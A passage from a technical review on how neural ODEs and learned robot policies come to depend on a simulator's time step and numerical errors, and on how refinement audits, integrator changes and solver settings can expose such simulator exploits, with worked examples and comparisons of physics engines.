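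The procedure alternates between lengthening the step until the network starts to adapt to it and shortening the step so that further training removes the adaptation. If training ends before the adaptation is removed, the final model may still depend on its step size, so it needs another test after training. The 10-point threshold can also miss smaller dependencies.

The check is still necessary with an adaptive solver that has a fixed tolerance. Ott and colleagues note that such solvers can severely underestimate their error when the network's output changes abruptly from one state to the next. The network also changes throughout training, so a tolerance that works at the beginning may be too loose later.

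### Why the oscillator model works at only one step

The weight on a spring shows how a network adapts to the step size used in training. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained two models on its motion, using exact positions and velocities sampled every 0.1 seconds. Each model was a single matrix of learned numbers, so both could in principle represent the true equation exactly. They trained one with Euler's method and the other with fourth-order Runge-Kutta.

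The Euler-trained model had very low error with a step of 0.1 seconds, but its error rose sharply at both smaller and larger steps. The Runge-Kutta model's error fell as the step shrank, then leveled off at a small value.

To see why, let $z = (x, v)$ be the position and velocity. In the units used earlier, the true equation is

$$\dot{z} = Jz, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

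Over a time $h$, the exact motion multiplies the state by the matrix $\exp(hJ)$, which rotates it by an angle $h$. One Euler step with the learned matrix $A$ multiplies the state by $I + hA$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Training therefore reaches zero error when

$$I + hA = \exp(hJ),$$

so that

$$A = \frac{\exp(hJ) - I}{h} = \frac{1}{h}\begin{pmatrix} \cos h - 1 & \sin h \\ -\sin h & \cos h - 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

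For $h = 0.1$, this gives

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.050 & 0.998 \\ -0.998 & -0.050 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries should be zero. Their negative values act like friction, removing exactly the energy that Euler's method adds at a step of 0.1 seconds.

The matrix $A$ gives the average rate of change over the next 0.1 seconds, not the rate at the current instant. With this average, a 0.1-second step of Euler's method gives the correct result. In the earlier example of the car, the average speed over the next second would likewise give the exact position. But an average over 0.1 seconds is wrong for a step of 0.05 or 0.2 seconds.

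If the test step is $k$, each Euler step with the learned matrix multiplies the energy by

$$1 + c\,k\,(k - h), \qquad c = \frac{2(1 - \cos h)}{h^2} \approx 0.999.$$

The factor is 1 only when $k = h$. At smaller steps the weight loses energy, and at larger steps it gains energy. After ten seconds, the energy relative to the starting value is:

| Test step (s) | Euler with the true equation | Euler with the learned equation |
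|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.107 | 2.689 |
| 0.1 | 2.705 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.648 | 0.606 |
| 0.025 | 1.284 | 0.472 |
| 0.01 | 1.105 | 0.407 |
| Limit at zero | 1.000 | 0.368 |

Both columns converge. The learned equation has a perfectly good limit, but it is the motion of a spring with friction. For this reason, Krishnapriyan and colleagues require more than convergence. Their criterion is

$$\lim_{h \to 0} \text{Error}(h) \lesssim \text{Error}(\Delta t),$$

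where $\Delta t$ is the training step. As the test step shrinks, the error must settle at about the same level as at the training step, or lower. They do not set an exact threshold, but report that failing models had errors orders of magnitude larger than passing ones at small steps. A pass means that the model has learned some continuous equation that fits the data. It does not guarantee that this is the true equation.

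The Runge-Kutta model passes because its solver needs much less correction. One Runge-Kutta step multiplies the state by

$$I + hA + \frac{(hA)^2}{2} + \frac{(hA)^3}{6} + \frac{(hA)^4}{24},$$

which is the beginning of the series for $\exp(hA)$. Setting this equal to $\exp(hJ)$ gives a matrix that differs from $J$ by only about $h^4/120$, or less than one part in a million at $h = 0.1$. The Runge-Kutta model therefore also adapts to its training step, but by a tiny amount.

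Krishnapriyan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an equation with a single variable. The error in the learned coefficient is at most $c\,\Delta t^p + |\varepsilon|$, where $c$ is now a different constant, $p$ is the order of the integrator and $\varepsilon$ covers all other training errors. The first term cancels out at the training step size, leaving only the effect of $\varepsilon$, but both terms contribute at very small test step sizes. With perfect training, even the Runge-Kutta model would have zero error at its training step size and a small error at others. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is usually large enough to hide this difference.

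The same reasoning works for nonlinear equations. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) derives the altered equation that a given solver and step size would turn into exactly the right data, and argues that training should approximate it. For Euler's method, the altered rate is, to first order in $h$, the true rate plus $\tfrac{h}{2}\ddot{x}$. For the spring, this correction is the friction in $A$. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) tested the idea by training networks with Euler, midpoint and fourth-order Runge-Kutta, then integrating the learned equations with very small steps. The resulting trajectories followed the predicted altered equations more closely than the true ones.

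### Other systems and sparse equation discovery

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the same contrast in four other systems: a nonlinear pendulum, a predator-prey model, a pendulum described in Cartesian coordinates, and a fluid flow with two counter-rotating vortices. They used the same network design with both solvers. The Euler-trained models were accurate only at the step size they were trained on, while the Runge-Kutta models became more accurate as the step size shrank and then leveled off.

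For the pendulum, they also tested new starting positions with a step of 0.001 seconds, a hundredth of the training step. The Runge-Kutta model followed the true motion, but the Euler-trained model soon drifted. In another pendulum experiment, the time between measurements varied around 0.05 seconds and some measurements were missing. The Euler-trained model still had its lowest error near the average interval and failed at smaller steps, even though the solver was given the actual intervals. Modest variation in the training step therefore did not prevent adaptation.

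Neural networks are not the only models that adapt. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, searches a list of candidate terms for a short equation that fits the data. It usually estimates rates of change by subtracting neighboring measurements, then fits the equation to these estimates without running a solver. The simplest estimate is

$$\frac{x_{n+1} - x_n}{\Delta t},$$

which leads to the same algebra as an Euler step. Models fitted this way were accurate only at the spacing of the data. Models fitted with a fourth-order estimate, which uses more neighboring points, passed the convergence test. This suggests that adaptation comes from fitting an equation to a coarse approximation of time, whatever the model or training algorithm.

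Krishnapriyan and colleagues excluded chaotic systems, systems whose solutions diverge, and extremely stiff systems, which combine very fast and very slow changes and so need tiny steps with ordinary solvers. Even an excellent model of a chaotic system soon departs from the measured path. Robots in contact with the ground can be both stiff and chaotic, so applying these results directly to them is risky.

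### Coarse training that did little harm

Onken and Ruthotto (2020) report a milder result in *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows*. Continuous normalizing flows are neural ODEs that gradually transform complicated data into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The model generates new data by running the equation backward, so it has to be reversible to be useful.

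Onken and Ruthotto trained a flow on MINIBOONE, a data set from a neutrino experiment, using fourth-order Runge-Kutta with only four steps of 0.25. They then tested the model at other step sizes without retraining it. A lower loss is supposed to mean a better fit. The inverse error is the average distance between a data point and where it ends up after the model runs forward and then backward.

| Test step | Loss | Inverse error |
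|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.916 | 0.277 |
| 0.5 | 10.122 | 0.0297 |
| 0.25 (training step) | 10.454 | 0.00145 |
| 0.05 | 10.502 | 0.00000034 |

Reducing the step from 0.25 to 0.05 made the loss only about half a percent worse, and the model became much more reversible. Training had taken about a tenth of the time needed with an accurate adaptive solver. On four other data sets, Onken and Ruthotto switched to the adaptive solver for testing. The loss stayed the same to two decimal places on two of them, improved slightly on a third, and worsened from −0.33 to −0.25 on the fourth, a record of household electricity use.

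The table also shows that the loss can mislead as an outcome score, because it improves at larger steps while the model becomes less reversible. The same happened to a model trained with the adaptive solver, whose loss fell from 10.636 to 9.082 when Onken and Ruthotto tested it with a step of 1. The loss fell because it was calculated inaccurately at that step, not because the model had adapted to large steps. This error would push an optimizer that could set its own step toward a large one, as happened when evolution produced soft robots with few cells.

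Onken and Ruthotto also found a case where coarse training did more damage. They trained a flow on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, using just two steps of 0.25. Its loss was close to that of models trained with finer steps, but it left visible artifacts in the bell-shaped distribution and was less reversible. Testing it with a smaller step of 0.05 still smoothed out some of the artifacts, whereas smaller steps had made Ott's coarsely trained classifiers fail.

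The integrator probably explains part of the contrast, since fourth-order Runge-Kutta leaves much less error for a network to adapt to than Euler's method does. But Ott and colleagues saw accuracy drop in Runge-Kutta models too when the training steps were large enough. The outcome score also matters, because a classifier can change its answer after a small shift in a data point, while the loss of a flow usually changes gradually.

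In *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, Li, Harlim and colleagues (2025) study chaotic systems, where long-run statistics are more informative than an exact path. They treat dependence on the solver as a key limitation of standard training. They add a training goal that compares the network's rates with the data through weighted averages over many measurements. This part of training does not use a solver, so it does not train the network to compensate for solver errors. They describe the resulting models as solver-agnostic.

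*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) also warns that a learned system may overfit the step size it was trained on. It proves that, for any desired accuracy, there is a network that stays within that accuracy at every step size below some limit, but not that ordinary training will find it. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) makes the related point that adding layers to a residual network does not necessarily bring it closer to a continuous equation if neighboring layers do very different things.

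### What carries over to policies in physics engines

A policy in a physics engine cannot change the equations of motion, but it can sometimes use its motors to compensate for the engine's numerical errors. Suppose a motor on the spring applies a force $-cv$, and an optimizer chooses $c$ to keep the weight bouncing at a constant height. With explicit Euler steps, the energy stays steady when $c = h$, so at a step of 0.1 seconds the optimizer would learn to brake slightly. If an auditor reduced the time step but kept the control period at 0.1 seconds, the weight would lose about 63 percent of its energy in ten seconds. The policy would have adapted to the step in almost the same way as the oscillator model.

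With semi-implicit Euler, the best value of $c$ is zero, so the policy would have nothing to compensate for. How much a policy adapts should therefore depend on the integrator as well as the step size. It should also depend on what the motors can affect, since a policy cannot easily correct an error in a passive joint or in a collision between loose objects.

How a system adapts to its step size also depends on its training objective. The oscillator model had to match real motion, so its training favored rates that canceled the solver's errors. A policy rewarded for speed doesn't have to match real motion and may amplify the errors instead, as the twitching swimmers did. Ott's classifiers are more like such a policy than the oscillator model is, because their training rewarded any movement of the data points that separated the classes.

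Policies can adapt to how a simulator handles time, as the firefighting agents described earlier did when their simulator rounded durations up. But that study did not test errors in simulated forces or contacts, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning* varied the control period, not the physics step.

None of these studies trains policies at several physics steps and then tests each policy at all the other steps. Such an experiment would show whether policies score best at their own training step, as the Euler-trained models do. The control period would have to stay fixed, because otherwise differences between the policies could come from the training schedule instead of the physics. In the path-planning study, shorter decision intervals meant fewer complete episodes for the same number of training steps, and the learning algorithm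 gave less weight to rewards at a given time in the future.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) offers a partial model for the experiment. It trained two policies for a four-legged robot in each of nine versions of a learned simulator, then ran them in a separate physics model. The versions differed only in how strongly the simulator had been compressed, so the results do not show an effect of step size. Both policies could walk if they came from one of three versions, and neither could if they came from the other six. Policies from the two most heavily damaged simulators stood still and ignored every command, yet they never fell and ranked third and fourth of the nine by total reward in the physics model. A test across step sizes would therefore need to measure walking directly, because a policy that does nothing could otherwise appear to work at every step size.

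## Which exploits does refinement reliably expose?

A refinement audit reliably exposes an exploit when four conditions hold. The behavior's advantage must come from step error or solver error, and the simulation must approach a limit as the step shrinks. The smallest step tested must be short enough to capture the event the behavior depends on, such as a collision. The outcome must also not be chaotic, because any small change could otherwise flip it.

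Optimizers also exploit ordinary programming mistakes, which may be unrelated to the time step. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which trained agents repeatedly found bugs in a simulated playground. The seekers eventually learned to surf on boxes to get past the hiders' forts. A smaller time step stops this kind of trick only if the bug depends on the step size.

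Simulations with contact between bodies can still converge as the time step $h$ shrinks. *Robust and Efficient Penetration-Free Elastodynamics without Barriers* (2025) tests a soft-body simulator on two one-dimensional contact problems with known solutions, and the errors in position and velocity shrink in proportion to the step. The same happens when two soft spheres collide in three dimensions, with errors measured against a run with a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Many robot simulators converge less well, partly because their contact laws change with $h$.

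In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) rolled a simulated one-meter cube down slopes of 0 to 30 degrees in several physics engines, always with a time step of 1 millisecond. A steeper slope should never produce fewer rolls. But in Bullet the cube lost most of its spin after the first collision on the 26-degree slope, and in ODE it rolled twice on the 21-degree slope, where it should have rolled once. Small changes in the starting conditions sometimes led to a different sequence of contacts and a very different result. Reducing the time step can have the same effect, so in such a scene, an outcome that changes at a smaller step is poor evidence of an exploit.

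*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compares versions of a simulator by classifying each pair of runs according to how far apart they are after a single step, before the motion can amplify the difference. Comparing whole runs would have wrongly indicated that the physics of one benchmark had changed.

### Energy added by the integrator

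Energy errors are common enough that developers look for them. *dm_control* (2020), which describes a set of simulated control tasks, attributes most instabilities in simulated physics to time discretization and warns that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting these instabilities. Its developers ran several kinds of learning agent on every task and revised the tasks until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit.

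The auditor can expose this kind of exploit by changing the integrator if the behavior involves little contact, and by reducing the step otherwise. Either test is more direct if the program tracks energy along with the score, comparing the total work done by the motors with the change in the robot's kinetic and potential energy. If nothing else in the scene can supply energy, any gain in excess of the motors' work is an error, because friction and damping only remove energy. When this excess and the score fall together as the step shrinks, integration error is the likely source of the advantage.

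Ordinary motion also has energy errors, which limit how small a gain the auditor can detect. *GAUGE* (2026) compares three current engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, with physical measurements. In tests of a swinging pendulum, all three accumulated energy error over longer runs, with both positive and negative values. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* examines a benchmark in which energy drift at the standard step size violated conservation more than a 30 percent error in a physical parameter did. Drift that large could easily mask a small exploit, but the exploit would become visible at smaller steps as the drift shrank.

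A smaller step does not improve the conservation of every quantity. Erez and colleagues found that engines which store each body's position separately conserved the linear momentum of a floating humanoid better at larger steps. Integration should not add errors to linear momentum in these engines, so the remaining drift was probably rounding error, which builds up over more steps. An auditor who sees momentum drift grow under refinement should therefore try higher numerical precision before suspecting that the behavior is an exploit.

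### Passing through thin objects

Suppose a point moves at 10 meters per second toward a wall 2 centimeters thick, and the simulator checks for overlap only at the end of each step. With a 5-millisecond step, the point moves 5 centimeters between checks. It can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, so the simulator never registers a collision.

Only changing when the checks run exposes this exploit. Tightening the solver tolerance doesn't expose it, because the solver never receives a contact to resolve. Changing the integrator doesn't help either, because every standard integrator computes the same positions for a free point moving at constant speed.

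If the wall's position is random, the chance that the point skips it is

$$1 - \frac{w}{vh} = 1 - \frac{2}{5} = 60\%,$$

where $w$ is the wall's thickness and $v$ the point's speed. Now suppose the simulator checks at 0 and 5 centimeters and the wall lies between them. Its front face must be somewhere between 0 and 3 centimeters. Halving the step adds a check at 2.5 centimeters, which falls inside the wall if the front face is between 0.5 and 2.5 centimeters. The check misses the wall if the front face is in the first or last half-centimeter of the range. One third of the passes therefore survive halving. Quartering the step puts the checks 1.25 centimeters apart, which is less than the thickness of the wall, so no pass survives.

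Thinner walls are harder to catch. After $n$ halvings, the share of the original passes that survive is

$$\frac{1 - 2^n w/(vh)}{1 - w/(vh)},$$

or zero once the distance between checks is no greater than the thickness of the wall. At the same speed and original step, this gives:

| Wall thickness | $h/2$ | $h/4$ | $h/8$ | $h/16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 cm | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
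| 5 mm | 89% | 67% | 22% | 0% |

Halving the step once is therefore a weak test, and for a 5-millimeter wall even an audit down to $h/8$ misses more than a fifth of the passes. The auditor can calculate the necessary step in advance by dividing the thickness of the thinnest relevant object by the highest speed at which anything approaches it. This requires knowing the original step, which researchers often leave out of their papers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, calls published time steps for individual tasks rare. One exception is the Shadow Hand task in the simulator Isaac Gym, whose published step is 1/120 second. An object moving at 1 meter per second travels 8.3 millimeters in that time, more than the thickness of many container walls.

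Shifting the start time also helps. Half of the positions checked at $h/2$ already missed the wall at $h$. If the auditor shifts the $h/2$ run by half its step, all of its checks are at new positions, and only one sixth of the passes remain instead of one third. Four runs at the original step, each starting 1.25 milliseconds after the previous one, together check every 1.25 centimeters, so at least one must hit the 2-centimeter wall. They take as much computing as one run at $h/4$, but they don't change $h$ or the simulator settings that depend on it.

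The auditor can shift a run by inserting one shortened step before the policy's first decision, but this works only if something is already moving. If everything starts at rest, the shortened step has to come later, shortly before the collision.

An optimizer that scored each behavior under slightly varied conditions would favor passes with the most room to spare, where the wall is midway between two checks. Halving the time step once would catch those passes, because it adds a check exactly in the middle. Without such variation, the scoring doesn't favor the middle, and the winning behavior could just as well be a pass that survives the halving.

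Detecting the overlap may not stop the point. Some engines push overlapping bodies apart along the shortest way out, so a point that lands in the far half of the wall comes out on the far side. At $h/4$, this would happen in a quarter of the passes that skipped the wall at $h$. At $h/8$, the point moves only 6.25 millimeters per step, so it always lands in the near half first.

Error-controlled integration is another way to test such passes. *CENIC* describes a demanding scene with thin objects, heavy arms and stiff joint controllers, where discrete time-stepping simulators have trouble with objects passing through each other, rattling and unstable contact forces. Its integrator eliminated all three problems and ran more than three times faster than real time.

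### Unstable joints and stiff contacts

Robots often hold their joints in place with a controller that acts like a spring and damper. The damper applies a torque $-B\omega$, where $\omega$ is the joint's speed and $B$ the strength of the damping. If the simulator calculates this torque at the start of each step and applies it throughout, the speed after one step is

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{hB}{I}\right)\omega,$$

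where $I$ is the moment of inertia of the moving part. When $hB/I$ exceeds 2, the damper overcorrects so much that the joint reverses direction at every step and moves faster each time.

In the robot hand simulated by Erez and colleagues, $B$ was 0.005 newton-meter-seconds per radian. A fingertip segment weighing 10 grams and measuring 2.5 centimeters long would have a moment of inertia of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ kilogram-square-meters, so the largest stable step would be about 0.8 milliseconds. With a step of 1 millisecond, each update multiplies the velocity by $-1.5$, so after ten steps the fingertip moves nearly 58 times as fast. With a step of 0.5 milliseconds, the factor is $-0.25$, and the motion dies out almost at once.

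An optimizer could draw free energy from such a joint, as the twitching swimmers did, up to any limit the simulator sets on speed or torque. Halving the step exposes the exploit clearly if it brings the step below the stability limit. The score then collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually, so an observed order of convergence calculated from steps on both sides of the limit is meaningless.

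Changing the integrator can expose the exploit without changing the step. An implicit integrator calculates the damping from the speed at the end of the step, which gives

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \frac{\omega}{1 + hB/I}.$$

The speed now falls at any step size. Hammoud, Olivieri and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Integration for Efficient and Accurate Multi-Body Simulation with Stiff Viscoelastic Contacts*, show how large the difference can be. They simulated a four-legged robot and a humanoid on a hard floor, modeled as very stiff springs and dampers. They compared explicit and implicit Euler with an exponential integrator, which solves the equations for the springs and dampers almost exactly and uses simple Euler steps for everything else. The largest steps at which the simulation remained stable, in milliseconds, were:

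| Motion | Explicit Euler | Implicit Euler | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged squat | 0.08 | 20 | 40 |
| Four-legged jump | 0.16 | 5 | 10 |
| Four-legged trot | 0.13 | 2 | 2 |
| Humanoid walk | 1.25 | 10 | 5 |

"Stable" here means only that the robot's positions and speeds stayed within bounds, so a stable run could still be inaccurate. Hammoud and colleagues also warn that implicit integrators introduce artificial viscosity. A behavior that scores lower with an implicit integrator may therefore have lost real energy as well as false energy. A run with explicit Euler and a very small step can help distinguish the two losses.

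Some instability should remain at smaller time steps. If the policy itself calculates the damping torque once per control period and holds it until the next decision, the formula's interval is the control period, not the physics step $h$. Reducing $h$ then leaves the shaking unchanged, and a real motor running the same program would shake too.

### Contact forces that have not converged

If a behavior exploits unfinished solver calculations, its score falls when the auditor tightens the solver's tolerance at a fixed time step. If the score stays the same or rises, that suggests a problem outside the solver. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in RoboTwin, a robot manipulation benchmark that uses the PhysX engine. In one task, a robot correctly placed a can in a basket, and the simulator then threw the can out at 22 meters per second.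 They also tested the can without a robot, placing it at 300 positions in and around the basket's walls, where it usually overlapped them. PhysX threw the can out in 91 percent of these tests, at a median speed of 8.8 meters per second. With about three times as many position iterations and eight times as many velocity iterations in the solver, it still threw the can out in 90 percent, and the median speed rose to 16.8 meters per second.

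More iterations could not help because the collision check was giving the solver bad data. In the recorded episodes, PhysX's check returned a median overlap of 21.5 millimeters between can and basket. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were a median of 15 millimeters apart. The check treated triangles below a fixed threshold, set in meters, as too small to have a meaningful shape. Even a right triangle with legs of 1.8 centimeters fell below it, so the check gave wrong results on small pieces of thin wall. Zhou and colleagues then lowered the threshold to the value used in a later version of PhysX. With that change, a learned policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at five container tasks, up from 89, and no object was thrown out.

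Zhou and colleagues did not vary the time step, but their explanation suggests that a smaller step would make the effect larger. PhysX removes the whole reported overlap within one step. Removing 21.5 millimeters in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second, so a 2-millisecond step would raise the speed to about 10.8 meters per second, unless the engine's limit on separation speed prevented it. Growth under refinement would show an auditor that something was wrong, but a pass rule that checks only for a falling score could miss it.

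Contact forces can also be badly wrong without changing a yes-or-no outcome. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-Playground*, simulated a robot gripper holding a 64-gram cube. The vertical force on the cube should equal its weight, about 628 millinewtons. With MuJoCo's Euler integrator, the average error was 1,740 millinewtons, almost three times the weight. With one of its implicit integrators, the average error was 0.039 millinewtons. The gripper held the cube in both cases, so an auditor who checked only whether it fell would have found no difference.

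The difference became visible when Jia and colleagues reduced the friction to 2 percent above the minimum needed to hold the cube. The cube should have stayed in place for the whole five-second test, but it fell after 0.08 seconds with Euler and after 2 seconds with the implicit integrator. *SimBenchmark*, a set of engine tests by Kang and Hwangbo, lists consistent slipping as a limitation of MuJoCo. The remaining slip may therefore come from the contact model instead of the integrator, and a smaller step might not remove it.

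### How sensitive are physics engines to the step?

Several later studies borrowed their methods from the 2015 comparison by Erez and colleagues. Hammoud and colleagues, for example, used its short restarts from a reference run with a time step of 1/64 millisecond, and measured the error over one control period. The restarts have to be short because, once a simulation has left the reference path, correct dynamics may carry it further away.

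These restarts test whether an engine's results are consistent across step sizes, but not whether its physics is correct. At the time, PhysX and Havok both ignored Coriolis forces, which affect how rotating bodies move, and reducing the time step does not correct this omission.

Restarts also require the engine to restore a saved state exactly, which some engines cannot do. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX does not restore all the data it keeps about bodies in contact. In one simulator built on it, restored runs drifted from the originals by millimeters to centimeters. Zhou and colleagues instead replayed each run from the beginning with the same motor commands, which reproduced it exactly. An auditor who restarts from saved states should first do so at the original time step, to learn how much of the difference comes from restarting alone.

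Like Erez and colleagues in their capsule test, Körber, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the largest step at which a task still succeeded. Their simulated industrial robot arm stacked small cylinders for 279 seconds. They counted a run as valid if the cylinders they tracked ended within 1 centimeter of their targets. The largest successful steps in the two studies, in milliseconds, were:

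| Engine | Holding a capsule (Erez and colleagues) | Stacking cylinders (Körber and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 | 7 (PyBullet) |
| ODE | 1/4 | 48 (Webots), 1 (Gazebo) |
| PhysX | 2 | not tested |
| MuJoCo | 16 | 3 |

The rankings nearly reverse. Webots uses a customized version of ODE and Gazebo uses ODE by default, yet their limits differ by a factor of 48. The tasks, software versions and controllers all differed. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo and say they made every effort to be objective, but their MuJoCo hand used implicit damping while their controllers for ODE and Bullet used explicit damping. The fingertip calculation above suggests that this difference alone could have forced ODE and Bullet to use much smaller steps. Körber and colleagues had no ties to any developer, but describe themselves as less than expert users. In Gazebo, their gripper's joints became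 unstable at 2 milliseconds, possibly because of how they had tuned its controller. In PyBullet and MuJoCo, the contact calculations failed first.

A simulation can also fail at a step smaller than its largest valid one. PyBullet succeeded at steps up to 7 milliseconds except at 4 milliseconds, where the tower collapsed shortly before the end. An auditor who used 4 milliseconds as the only smaller step would have rejected a behavior that worked at every other step up to 7. In a separate test, Körber and colleagues dropped a tight cube of 216 balls and didn't try to define correct final positions, because the motion was chaotic.

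In a more recent comparison, Jia and colleagues had a robot arm grip a cube, a ball or a bottle and shake it hard, with 30 trials for each object. The table shows in how many of the 90 trials the gripper kept hold of the object.

| Engine | Step of 2 ms | Step of 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo, implicit | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo, implicit with extra slip correction | 4 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 0 | 10 |
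| Isaac Sim | 60 | 60 |
| Genesis | 60 | 60 |
| MotrixSim on a CPU | 90 | 90 |
| MotrixSim on a GPU | 90 | 74 |

MotrixSim is Jia and colleagues' own engine, so here too the developers' engine did better. Changing the time step fivefold made little or no difference for most engines, while changing the engine turned complete failure into complete success. Over this range, the disagreement therefore comes mostly from contact models, solvers and settings. Two step sizes are too few to tell whether the results would hold at smaller steps, such as 0.1 milliseconds.

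In nearly all of these tests, larger steps made a sound behavior fail. An exploit instead works at larger steps and fails at smaller ones. Only one result in the table shows this pattern. In MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, the grasp held the object in ten trials at 10 milliseconds and in none at 2. Nobody had optimized the grasp to benefit from the larger step, but an optimizer that tried many grasps at 10 milliseconds could select the ones that work only at that step size.

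### How often does an audit catch an exploit?

These studies measure how sensitive simulations are to the time step, but not how often refinement catches an exploit. No published study seems to have measured that. Zhou and colleagues come closest, although they changed solver settings and physical parameters instead of the time step. Their tool, SimuGuard, flags an object that leaves a contact faster than gravity or the robot could have moved it, then replays the episode with the same motor commands and one setting changed.

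Replays by Zhou and colleagues show why a changed outcome is not enough to identify an exploit. LingBot-VA failed the can-and-basket task 23 times. The simulator had thrown the can out in 21 of these failures, and the other two had no such error. Limiting how fast PhysX could separate overlapping bodies, starting at the first step, turned 19 of the 21 into successes, but it did the same for both of the others. Making the can ten times heavier also turned both into successes, and using more solver iterations turned one of them. Any change made at the start slightly alters everything that follows, so it can change outcomes that had nothing to do with the error.

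Changing the setting just before the suspicious event gives a cleaner result. Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed of only the thrown object, from 0.1 seconds before the event until 0.2 seconds after it. Applying the same brief limit to 133 episodes without an error changed none of their outcomes. An auditor could similarly run a behavior at its original step until shortly before a suspicious jump or collision, then switch to a smaller step.

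Successes that depended on a simulator error are the closest thing to exploits in their data. In the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 episodes in which the simulator had thrown an object, sometimes because the can happened to land back in the basket. With the brief limit in place, 10 of the 19 became failures. But nobody had selected these episodes for their high scores from thousands of candidates, so the proportion is weak evidence of how well an audit would work on behaviors that an optimizer had selected.

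Zhou and colleagues also checked how often SimuGuard's flags were correct. In the can-and-basket task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult comparison clips. On two other benchmarks, 26 and 30 percent of the checked flags were real errors, and one of 200 unflagged episodes contained an error. A detector that works well on one task can therefore produce mostly false alarms on another, and a refinement audit could have the same problem.

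To measure refinement's detection rate, researchers would need many behaviors optimized at a coarse time step and an independent way to identify the exploits among them, such as tests on real robots. They could then halve the step one, two or three times and count how many exploits each refinement catches and how many sound behaviors it rejects.

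## Why do simulators with contact often lack a limit to converge to?

The formulas for estimating a limit assume that results approach one as the steps shrink, and that this limit solves the equations the simulator is meant to solve. Without contact, even a crude engine usually meets both conditions. The FAQ in ODE's *Manual* includes a user's test in which a body fell for ten seconds under a gravity of 10 m/s². A single ten-second step moved the body 1,000 meters instead of the correct 500, while a thousand steps of 0.01 seconds moved it about 500.

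When a simulation includes contact, shrinking the time step can go wrong in three ways that people often confuse. The contact settings may represent a different material at each step size. The simulator may approach a limit that differs from the stated friction law. Or the stated law may have no ordinary solution, or several, because it treats bodies as perfectly rigid. Each problem needs a different remedy, and not all of them show up as a score that keeps changing as the step shrinks.

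### Contact settings that change with the step

ODE keeps touching bodies apart with the help of two numbers. The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in the next step. The constraint force mixing parameter (CFM) lets bodies sink into each other in proportion to the force between them. Catto (2011), in *Soft Constraints*, a talk by the developer of the game engine Box2D, recalls taking the two for "fudge factors" at first. But they correspond exactly to a spring and a damper. For a spring of stiffness $k$ and a damper of strength $d$, ODE gives

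$$\text{ERP} = \frac{hk}{hk+d}, \qquad \text{CFM} = \frac{1}{hk+d}.$$

Solving for the physical quantities gives

$$k = \frac{\text{ERP}}{h\cdot\text{CFM}}, \qquad d = \frac{1-\text{ERP}}{\text{CFM}}.$$

The step $h$ appears in the stiffness but not in the damping. If an auditor keeps ERP and CFM fixed and makes the step ten times smaller, the floor becomes ten times stiffer while its damping stays the same, so objects bounce more.

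Suppose a 10-kilogram body lands on a floor with an ERP of 0.5 and a CFM of 0.0025. At a step of 10 milliseconds, these settings act like a spring of 20,000 newtons per meter with a damper of 200 newton-seconds per meter. The table shows the body's rebound speed as a share of its landing speed when the auditor keeps either the two settings or the spring and damper fixed. The calculation ignores gravity during the short contact.

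| Step (ms) | Stiffness with fixed settings (N/m) | Rebound with fixed settings | Rebound with fixed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 66% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 87% | 54% |
| Limit at zero | infinite | 100% | 54% |

If the material stays fixed as the time step shrinks, the rebound settles at 54 percent, and the low value at 10 milliseconds is ordinary step error. But if the settings stay fixed instead, the floor approaches a perfectly elastic one. A hopping robot would then hop higher at every refinement, and the auditor couldn't tell from this whether the original hop was an exploit.

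ODE's default CFM depends on floating-point precision. It is $10^{-5}$ in single precision and $10^{-10}$ in double. With the default ERP of 0.2 and a step of 10 milliseconds, these values give a contact stiffness of 2 million newtons per meter in single precision and 200 billion in double. An auditor who switches to double precision to rule out rounding error, without setting CFM by hand, also makes every contact 100,000 times stiffer.

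If CFM is zero, the contact is rigid and the outcome may not settle at all. A body that lands at speed $v$ overlaps the floor by some depth $p$ between zero and $hv$ before ODE detects the contact, depending on where in the step it touched down. To remove the fraction ERP of this overlap in one step, the engine pushes the body out at a speed of

$$\text{ERP}\cdot\frac{p}{h},$$

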